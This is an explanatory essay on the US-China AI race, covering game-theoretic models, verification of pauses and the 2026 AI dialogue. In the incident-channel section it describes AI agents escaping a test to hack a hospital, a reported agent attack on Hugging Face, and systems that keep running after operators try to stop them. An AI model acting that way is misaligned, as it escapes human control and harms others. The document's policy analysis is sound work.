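For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.25, the left-hand side is 1.5. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, so knowing the other's plans wouldn't change its choice. If *c* is 2, each prefers to match the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

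The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result and argues, like *The Manhattan Trap*, that the race is probably a trust dilemma. In its simplest model, if neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gets a payoff of *W* if its AI is safe and suffers a loss of *D* if it is not. The prisoner's dilemma ends when the probability of disaster is above

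*W* / (*W* + *D*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because it is about whether a government would build if its rival did not.

Fear of losing still matters when a government is unsure whether its rival will hold back. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that disaster is nine times as bad as losing. With the post's payoffs, a government that puts the risk of disaster at 15% should hold back only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. At a 30% risk, it needs to be only 26% sure. Evidence about the rival's intentions is therefore most useful when both sides see a real but moderate danger.

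Information also helps more when the two sides choose repeatedly. In the RAND report's repeated version, countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies this to companies that agree to pace their work. It assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible to rivals, and bring profits and risk, only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rivals respond, so it gains more by breaking the agreement. American companies have been holding more of their best models back from the public, which in this model makes an agreement harder to keep. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, each team chooses only once, so no team can use what it learns to punish cheating.

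A government might also use better information to decide when to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in the simplest version, even though cooperation would bring more economic growth. Allowing preemptive strikes makes the model less stable, although adding shared dangers such as misalignment could make cooperation possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who found that a rival's estimated time to completing a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its program does. If AI is similar, proof that a rival was six months from superintelligence could be more dangerous than a suspicion that it was close.

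### When would a country choose a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Each of two states either pauses, which they assume removes the danger, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Four variables determine the result:

- the capability gap between the states
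- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control, *C*, compared with a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the stronger state less certain to win

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race. They describe four possible situations. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

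Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Will pause if the rival pauses | Will pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Anyone who thinks that losing control of superintelligence could end civilization would probably put *C* well above 1.6. Two equal states that shared this view could keep a moratorium, but in the first row, a state that put *C* at 8.9 or below would need confidence in the other.

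A capability gap makes it harder to persuade the laggard to pause. With a gap of 0.2 and the other variables as in the first row, the leader will join a mutual pause at any *C*, but the laggard will join only if *C* is above about 3.6. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This resembles the finding in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a capable laggard may take risks that an equal would not.

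In this model, states know the gap between them but not who will succeed in building superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues leave mistaken or uncertain beliefs about that gap to future work. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, they expect that more uncertainty would make a moratorium easier. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is often safer than private information, which gives some reason to doubt that expectation.

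Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, so a moratorium may be closer to their interests than critics assume. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the AI safety order that President Trump has since repealed. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The paper's optimism about timing depends on these points, though its algebra does not.

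### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Most of these models end the race when one side wins. If the country that comes second can still build a dangerous system, the effect on safety depends on how the two risks combine. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat overall safety as a weighted average of both sides' efforts. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer, so the race becomes more dangerous. In a comment on the forum post, its author supposes instead that a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a disaster. Each additional system then adds danger, and if the danger is high enough, a government does better to pause even if its rival builds. Adding the risks seems more realistic for misaligned AI, since a careful company's precautions wouldn't stop a careless company's system from escaping.

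The models also assume that a disaster harms both sides equally, so a laggard gains nothing if the leader fails. If a disaster destroyed only the side that caused it, and the other side then won by default, the laggard would have a reason to wait and see whether the leader failed. Redoing the two-team calculation on that basis gives safety of (1 + *d*)/(1 + *e*), or about 0.87 in the earlier example instead of 0.6. A shared disaster therefore encourages more recklessness than one that destroys only the side responsible.

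Players may also be less calculating than those in the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis included their position in the race and what had happened earlier. Some kept choosing unsafe development even at substantial risk to themselves. If officials react the same way, wrongly believing that they are behind could be enough to make them reckless. But the participants weren't running governments, and the risk fell on the individual player instead of on everyone.

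The least realistic assumption may be that both sides agree about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which differing beliefs about whose system would be safe give a player an extra reason to go first. Each side could know exactly how capable the other was and still rush, because it trusted only itself to build the technology safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state facing a rival less worried about disaster also cuts its own safety, so a careful government can't fully protect itself by judging the risk correctly. Expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, when states on average consider disaster worse. Evidence that a powerful AI system is dangerous would therefore do more good if the rival's leaders also saw and believed it.

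## Can one side verify that the other is holding back?

One government could check fairly well whether another is training a very large AI model, because that takes thousands of chips. Checking how the other government uses the models it already has would be much harder. The United States and China have not agreed to inspections of either kind. In 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but both depend on what each side chooses to disclose.

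One of the main arguments against a pause is that neither side can check whether the other has paused. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview recorded in Rome that May, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Whether China had paused is a factual question that a government could answer if it had a reliable way to check.

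The payoffs used earlier for the trust dilemma give some idea of how reliable the checks would have to be. A government that put the risk of disaster at 15% should hold back only if it was at least 63% sure that its rival would too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure. Its monitoring would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time and would wrongly accuse an honest one 5% of the time. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance that the rival is holding back becomes

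0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20)

or about 83%, which is enough. Monitoring that caught only 30% of cheats would raise it to about 58%, which is not. A government that assumed the worst, and began only 20% sure, would reach just 54% after a clean result from the better system. It would need a second, independent one before it could safely wait.

### What there is to check

A country could hold back by limiting its large training runs, its internal use of AI, its deployment of AI to others, or how fast its AI systems do AI research, and each of these leaves different evidence.

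Large training runs leave the most evidence. President Biden's executive order, since repealed, asked developers to report any run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 simple operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so such a run would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days. At 1 to 2 kilowatts each, the chips would draw roughly 30 to 60 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites.

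A stricter limit is harder to police. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, which would use about as much power as one or two large supermarkets. MIRI's draft therefore relies on registering and monitoring groups of chips as small as the equivalent of about 16 H100s.

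Public deployment is easy to see once it has happened, but deployment to a military or an intelligence agency may leave no public trace. Internal use is even harder to detect, because satellite images can't distinguish it from training.

Automated research may be the hardest to check. A company could stop training large models and set thousands of copies of its best one to work on better training methods. It would then end the pause further ahead than it began, without breaking a limit on training. This is plausible, since Anthropic kept up its smaller-scale research when it delayed its next model. A rule against such work would have to define which research counts, and inspectors would have to know what the copies were doing.

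### Openness can reassure and expose

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone. Each side needs enough openness to see that the other is complying. But the same openness can show an adversary where the weapons are, how good they are and how to defeat them. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union.

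Iraq had grounds for this fear. United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons for most of the 1990s. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the organizations that protected Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those organizations' buildings a few weeks earlier.

A deal is possible only if each side can tolerate as much openness as the other needs to trust it. On an invented scale of openness from 0 to 10, if Washington needs at least 6 to trust a Chinese limit and Beijing can tolerate no more than 4, they cannot reach a deal. Better sensors could lower Washington's minimum by revealing more about compliance for each secret they expose, and better protection against theft and attack could raise Beijing's maximum.

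Both countries would risk a lot by opening their AI laboratories to inspectors. An inspector who watched an American company train a model might learn its unpublished methods, and someone with access to the company's computers might copy the model itself. China would have to reveal how few advanced chips it has, including any that smugglers had brought in. Both countries would have to disclose the locations of their data centers, which an enemy could then sabotage or bomb. Inspection would also reveal the gap between the two programs, and a country that learns its rival is close may have a reason to strike first.

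The nuclear powers found some ways around this trade-off. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile that looked like a banned one when sealed in its canister. The inspectors x-rayed part of the canister to identify the missile without seeing its whole design. Several proposals for AI also aim for checks that answer one question and reveal little else.

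### Methods of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) offers one of the most detailed verification plans. It defines a mechanism as a method or technology that does at least one part of verification, such as inspecting chips to confirm that nobody has sent them to an undeclared data center. A layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could do all of the verification on its own. A country can use several layers, so that it may still detect cheating if one of them fails.

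Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. The plan covers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and the researchers warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

If each of the six layers caught half of all cheats, independently of the others, together they would miss about 1.6%. But some cheating defeats several layers at once. A secret site with undeclared chips would escape the three layers that depend on hardware. The other three, which depend on people, would miss it 12.5% of the time if each really did catch half of such cheats independently.

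*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Analysts can study satellite images, customs data and financial records without a rival's permission. Inspectors need the rival's consent, and chips that report on themselves require rules about how manufacturers build them. A government that distrusts its rival can start using the first group without the rival's cooperation, but those methods are better at detecting data centers and large purchases than at showing how they are used.

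A chip register would list every advanced AI chip by serial number, owner and location. New chips are fairly easy to list because few factories can make them, but existing chips are harder. If a country has a million of them and the first count misses 5%, its government could have 50,000 unmonitored chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Inspectors could visit a random sample of registered chips to make sure they hadn't moved, but this wouldn't find the unregistered ones.

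Power meters in a data center can show when chips are working hard, and devices on the cables between chips can show how they exchange data. Inspectors need another method to learn what the chips are computing without seeing the company's secrets. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the data and the program, and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, which identifies it without revealing its contents. Inspectors later choose a stretch of training and rerun it on a secure computer. If the result matches the fingerprint, the developer told the truth about that stretch.

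Rerunning a random sample of a data center's work would take less computing than rerunning all of it. If a forbidden job took up 1% of the work, 300 randomly chosen checks would hit it at least once about 95% of the time. If it took up 0.1%, they would hit it only about 26% of the time. The method would usually catch big training runs but often miss small experiments. A developer could also describe forbidden research as permitted work for customers, and a rerun would confirm only that the program did what the developer declared. Large runs don't always repeat exactly, even with the same data. Both governments would also have to trust the computer that does the rerun, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

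Chips could have built-in checks that show roughly where they are. A chip would hold a secret key and use it to answer signals from a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. A more ambitious design would have the chip report on its computations, or stop working when a license runs out.

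An owner who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so the chip has to resist tampering by a government with time and skilled engineers. Both sides also have to be satisfied that the chip does nothing beyond the agreed check. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. If an American company built a check into chips for China, Chinese officials could reasonably see it as a way to spy on China or switch the chips off. A shared check would probably need a design that engineers from both countries could examine.

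Inspectors on site can ask questions, read internal documents and notice things that no sensor was designed to detect. They are the best hope of checking internal use and automated research, and they need little new technology. But they also reveal the most about the host, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors are easy to mislead if they see only what their hosts declare. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center, at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists did secret weapons work in other buildings there. In countries that accepted a new protocol, nuclear inspectors later gained broader rights, including access to some undeclared sites.

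Whistleblowers may reveal a secret project that no inspector has heard of, and what its leaders intend. A project is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 300 people, the chance of at least one report is about 78%, and with 30 it is about 14%. If AI systems take over much of the research, fewer people will need to know about a project, so whistleblowing will become less likely as the systems become more dangerous.

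Whistleblowers are also more useful in some countries than in others. An American employee who goes to a journalist or a member of Congress may lose her job, but a Chinese employee who reported to a foreign body could face prison. In the Soviet Union, for example, only Pasechnik's defection revealed the true size of the biological weapons program. A verification system that relied on whistleblowers could therefore give Beijing a better view of American companies than Washington had of Chinese ones.

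| Method | What it detects best | What it exposes | Main way around it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Moved or missing chips | Size and location of the chip stock | Chips never registered | Feasible now for new chips |
| Data-center monitoring | Large training runs | Little, if the sensors are well designed | Unmonitored sites, false labels | Meters exist, shared reruns need development |
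| Checks built into chips | Location and perhaps type of work | Data-center locations | Tampering, older chips | Simple location checks exist, secure reporting does not |
| Inspectors | Internal use and research | Methods, plans and possibly models | Undeclared sites, coached staff | Possible now with permission |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Whatever the insider knows | Small teams, threats | Possible now, but uneven |

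The speed of verification matters as well as its accuracy. If a training run takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s, a country with 290,000 hidden H100s could finish it in 10. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that a cheat gains more the longer the cheating stays hidden. If leading American laboratories are only a few months apart, a check that takes three months to find cheating would come too late to help a competitor that had kept its word.

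### Slowing down together

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way for companies to begin without waiting for a treaty. It called first for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, then for the industry to coordinate its pace, and finally for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

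An evaluator who works inside a company can see models before their release and ask how staff use them, which reveals much of what chip counts miss. This also protects the company's secrets better than visits from competitors' staff would, so the trade-off between verification and secrecy is milder than it is between governments. But the evaluator needs access to unreleased models and internal records, and the freedom to report bad news. If the company can choose which projects the evaluator sees, or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, its competitors have little reason to worry less.

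Evaluators in San Francisco would also do little to reassure Chinese officials, who would have to trust an American or British organization to tell the truth about American companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba have made no matching commitment. Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead, so a Chinese official could accept that evaluators were monitoring Anthropic's safety and still suspect that the company was using the time to get further ahead.

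Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, suggests a narrower starting point in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A rule about release would be easier to check than a pause, because each government could test the other country's published models and see whether they behaved as the developer had reported. American and British testers already do this with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. But a company could follow such a rule and still use an untested model internally for months.

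### The dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments had tried to discuss AI before, in Geneva in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the lack of progress to mismatched aims. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie's analysts still oppose easing those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. There is some support for their position, because the United States would find it hard to check whether China was keeping a promise to test models carefully, and hard to recover exported chips if it wasn't.

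President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a Chinese commerce ministry briefing, reported that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Including AI in the trade talks gave it a regular slot and the attention of senior officials. It also put safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so negotiators may still face the pressure to trade one for the other that troubled the Geneva talks.

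That month, Bessent said he hoped to reach agreement on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. On September 25 and 26, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which were nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", or SI, where China's State Council wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses SI for artificial intelligence in general, including today's chatbots, so the American text didn't announce talks about machines that surpass people at nearly everything.

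Loose wording does little harm in talks about superintelligence, but inspectors can't check a ban unless both sides agree on what counts as superintelligence. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in November without going into a specific definition.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and lasted about an hour. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help each government understand the other's results, but it wouldn't show whether a company had run the tests.

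The presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent described the most specific result, telling CNBC on November 20 that both men had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi as saying more broadly that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from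 the talks.

The military understanding has some precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more and is much harder to check. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target. Records from the command system could show who approved what, but no military would let an adversary read them, because they would also show how it fights.

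The next formal session of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it went ahead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Analysts were unimpressed by the Shenzhen meeting. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a China institute at a Taiwanese university, said in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* that Beijing had achieved its goal of dragging things out and continuing to talk. That may be right about trade, where Beijing had delivered only part of the farm purchases it promised. It's less clear that delay favors Beijing on AI, since American models are ahead.

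Neither government has accepted any limit on developing AI, so for now an inspector would have nothing to verify. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips and on the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent them. China's commerce ministry called the rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, and also condemned US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

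The new chip rules show how export controls can get in the way of verification. Chinese companies that rent chips openly in Malaysia, for example, leave contracts and payment records that an inspector could examine. If the rules push them toward smuggled or Chinese-made chips, foreigners will find it harder to count their chips. The United States may still think that slowing Chinese developers outweighs this drawback, but the controls make a future chip register harder to start.

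### What an incident channel can show

An incident channel lets one side quickly warn the other that something has gone wrong. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape during a test and break into an American hospital's network. Without a warning, officials in Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and some would want to retaliate. A message from Beijing explaining the accident and offering technical details could give them a reason to wait. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a similar accident, although both companies were American.

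A warning also gives some indirect evidence of restraint. If Beijing reports an accident and says the company has stopped using the model, American analysts can check whether the attacks stop. They may also learn from the model's later releases whether the developer fixed the fault. But they would be relying on China's word that nobody is still running it elsewhere.

Governments can learn much less from a rival's silence than from its incident reports. Silence might mean that no serious accident has happened, that a company hid one from its government, or that the government decided not to mention it. A country racing in secret would send no reports, but neither would a careful country that had no accidents. Reporting can also be risky, because an alert about an agent that broke out of a secure test reveals that the sender has an agent capable of doing so. The sender may worry that its rival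 will respond by speeding up.

The two governments have left the rules vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observes that their public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, each side can claim that an embarrassing accident wasn't serious enough to report. A written list of reportable events would make this harder. It could include any case in which an AI system gains access to another country's computers without permission, or keeps running after its operators try to stop it.

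With such a list, the channel could become a test of honesty. American agencies detect some attacks on American networks on their own. If they traced five of them to escaped Chinese AI agents and Beijing had already reported four, they would have some reason to believe Beijing's other reports. If Beijing had reported none, they would know not to rely on its silence. Chinese agencies could judge Washington in the same way. The test would take years, and it would work better for accidents that cross borders than for training runs that stay inside a data center.

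The history of nuclear agreements supports handling warnings and limits separately. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement didn't restrict missiles. The first limits on missile launchers came in a separate deal in 1972, and each side could check the other's compliance with its own satellites.

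A 1998 agreement between the US and Chinese armed forces on safety at sea and in the air is a closer precedent. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that officers from both countries met under it in Shanghai the week of the Shenzhen summit, discussed how to avoid unsafe encounters, and agreed an agenda for 2027. But those meetings had stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defense chiefs. An AI channel that closed in the same way would be unavailable during a crisis over Taiwan, when an escaped AI agent would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

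## Is it prudent to assume the worst?

Assuming the worst about a rival is prudent when it leads a government to buy protection that costs little and would be useful even if the assumption is wrong. It is much harder to justify when it leads the government to deploy an AI system that could itself cause a disaster. Most of the reasoning behind worst-case planning supports only buying protection, but people often use it to argue for early deployment.

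### The case for preparing

A government that prepares for a threat that never comes wastes money and effort. One that ignores a real threat may never get a chance to put things right. If preparing costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the threat is above

*C* / *L*

A $10 billion program that would prevent $1 trillion in damage is worth its cost if the chance of the threat is more than 1%. A planner can therefore think a threat very unlikely and still be right to prepare for it.

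The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, argues that the September 11 attacks and COVID-19 did so much harm partly because officials had failed to imagine them. He would rather raise a false alarm about AI than miss a real danger. But he is worried about AI in both countries and wants to slow development until people are sure they can control it, so precaution alone isn't a reason for a government to race.

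Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, use worst-case reasoning to argue for competing with China. They think AI is a race without a finish line, like the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. A country that falls behind in such a race can recover, but it is vulnerable until it does. If China pulled ahead and its leaders expected the advantage to fade, they might move against Taiwan while they could, so even a brief Chinese lead could result in war. Prasad and Welch want the United States to increase its lead unless fears that AI threatens human survival become overwhelming.

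In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025), both at RAND, mostly call for readiness, although the title sounds like a call to hurry. They point out that policymakers could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They want officials to be ready to change their plans, to prepare for difficult tradeoffs, and to take practical steps now that reduce risk and make the United States more competitive. Becoming more competitive might mean deploying some systems sooner, but their other recommendations don't imply that. Their worst case includes not only China being ahead but also disruption from AI itself, whoever builds it.

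### Would second place be permanent?

The argument for haste depends on a rival's victory being irreversible. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing often run together:

- AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage over the others.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
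- Racing would still be the best choice after China and others had reacted.

Someone can accept that AI will be enormously powerful and still doubt the last two. The post notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents, and that its advantage over China is much smaller. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that militaries adapt to each other in ways that limit easy victories, even for a side with perfect intelligence. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence.

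In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Chorev himself has since predicted that major powers will find it harder than they hoped to turn an advantage in AI into geopolitical dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources and markets.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the American nuclear monopoly brought unparalleled influence but lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and that the arms race that followed put the country in more danger than ever before. The monopoly ended because nothing stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A superintelligent system might be able to stop a rival's program, so the precedent doesn't rule out a permanent advantage. But it shows that a lead can be temporary, so a planner who treats second place as certain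 and permanent defeat is assuming something that still has to be shown.

### Can a lead buy safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of that lead for extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself, then oversee an international safety regime from its position of strength.

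A country with a six-month lead can test for several more months and still come first. Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of that lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that current American safety bills would add about 1% to the cost of training a large model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. He puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. An extra 2% would cut the advantage to about 9.8 times, which on his figures would shorten the lead by three to six days. This estimate covers rules about testing and disclosure, whereas holding a model back for six weeks would shorten the lead by the full six weeks.

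How a country gets its lead also matters. If a company skips three months of checks to get three months ahead, using the lead for safety work only makes up for the checks it skipped. A lead that comes from having more chips, or from keeping secrets from a rival, doesn't require skipping checks. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports export controls and better security more strongly than it supports early deployment.

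Someone also has to be willing to give up some of the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would care about a safety regime, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration does. Proposals to make slowing down more likely involve deciding in advance when to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* calls for work to halt past set risk thresholds, and for technical staff as well as leaders to be able to start an emergency pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to buy time, and to set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Past a threshold, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down in this way would outweigh the downsides.

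A large lead may also provoke the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the country might hold back. It might not understand what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or the country might believe it can still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at such a scale, and the case for racing depends on both sides understanding the stakes. The remaining possibility is that the country believes it can still win, which implies a close race in which the leader has little time to spend on safety.

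Real governments may be slower to react. Rendall and colleagues think many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed opponent over seemingly harmless computing. An American lead could be fairly safe while Beijing stays unconvinced, but would become more dangerous as the technology's power became clear.

### Assuming the worst about one's own AI

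The main reply to worst-case reasoning is that it must apply to alignment as well as to the rival. A planner who assumes that China is six months from superintelligence, and that American superintelligence will do as it is told, is assuming the worst only about China. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes roughly this combination of views in Washington. The Trump administration was skeptical that AI might escape control, and current and former White House insiders saw losing the lead to China as the bigger danger.

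Skepticism is hard to justify because the evidence doesn't rule out misalignment. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Survey answers about an unfamiliar technology are weak evidence, but worst-case planning is meant for dangers that people can't rule out.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Anyone who races because the technology is that powerful should therefore see losing control of it as a threat to national survival. They don't say how likely loss of control is. Even a system that stayed under control would give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home, which could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend.

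Applying the rule to both sides can change the decision. In the invented example of a government choosing whether to wait a year, a 50% chance that the rival would come first favored deploying at once, because the government put the risk from its own system at only 10%. Suppose it is also pessimistic about its own system, and puts the risk at 30% now and 5% after a year of repairs. Deploying now has an expected loss of 0.30 and waiting has one of about 0.23, so it should wait. If the repairs failed and the risk stayed at 30%, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.35, which is worse than deploying now. A government that saw no way to reduce the danger would have to ask whether to deploy such a system at all.

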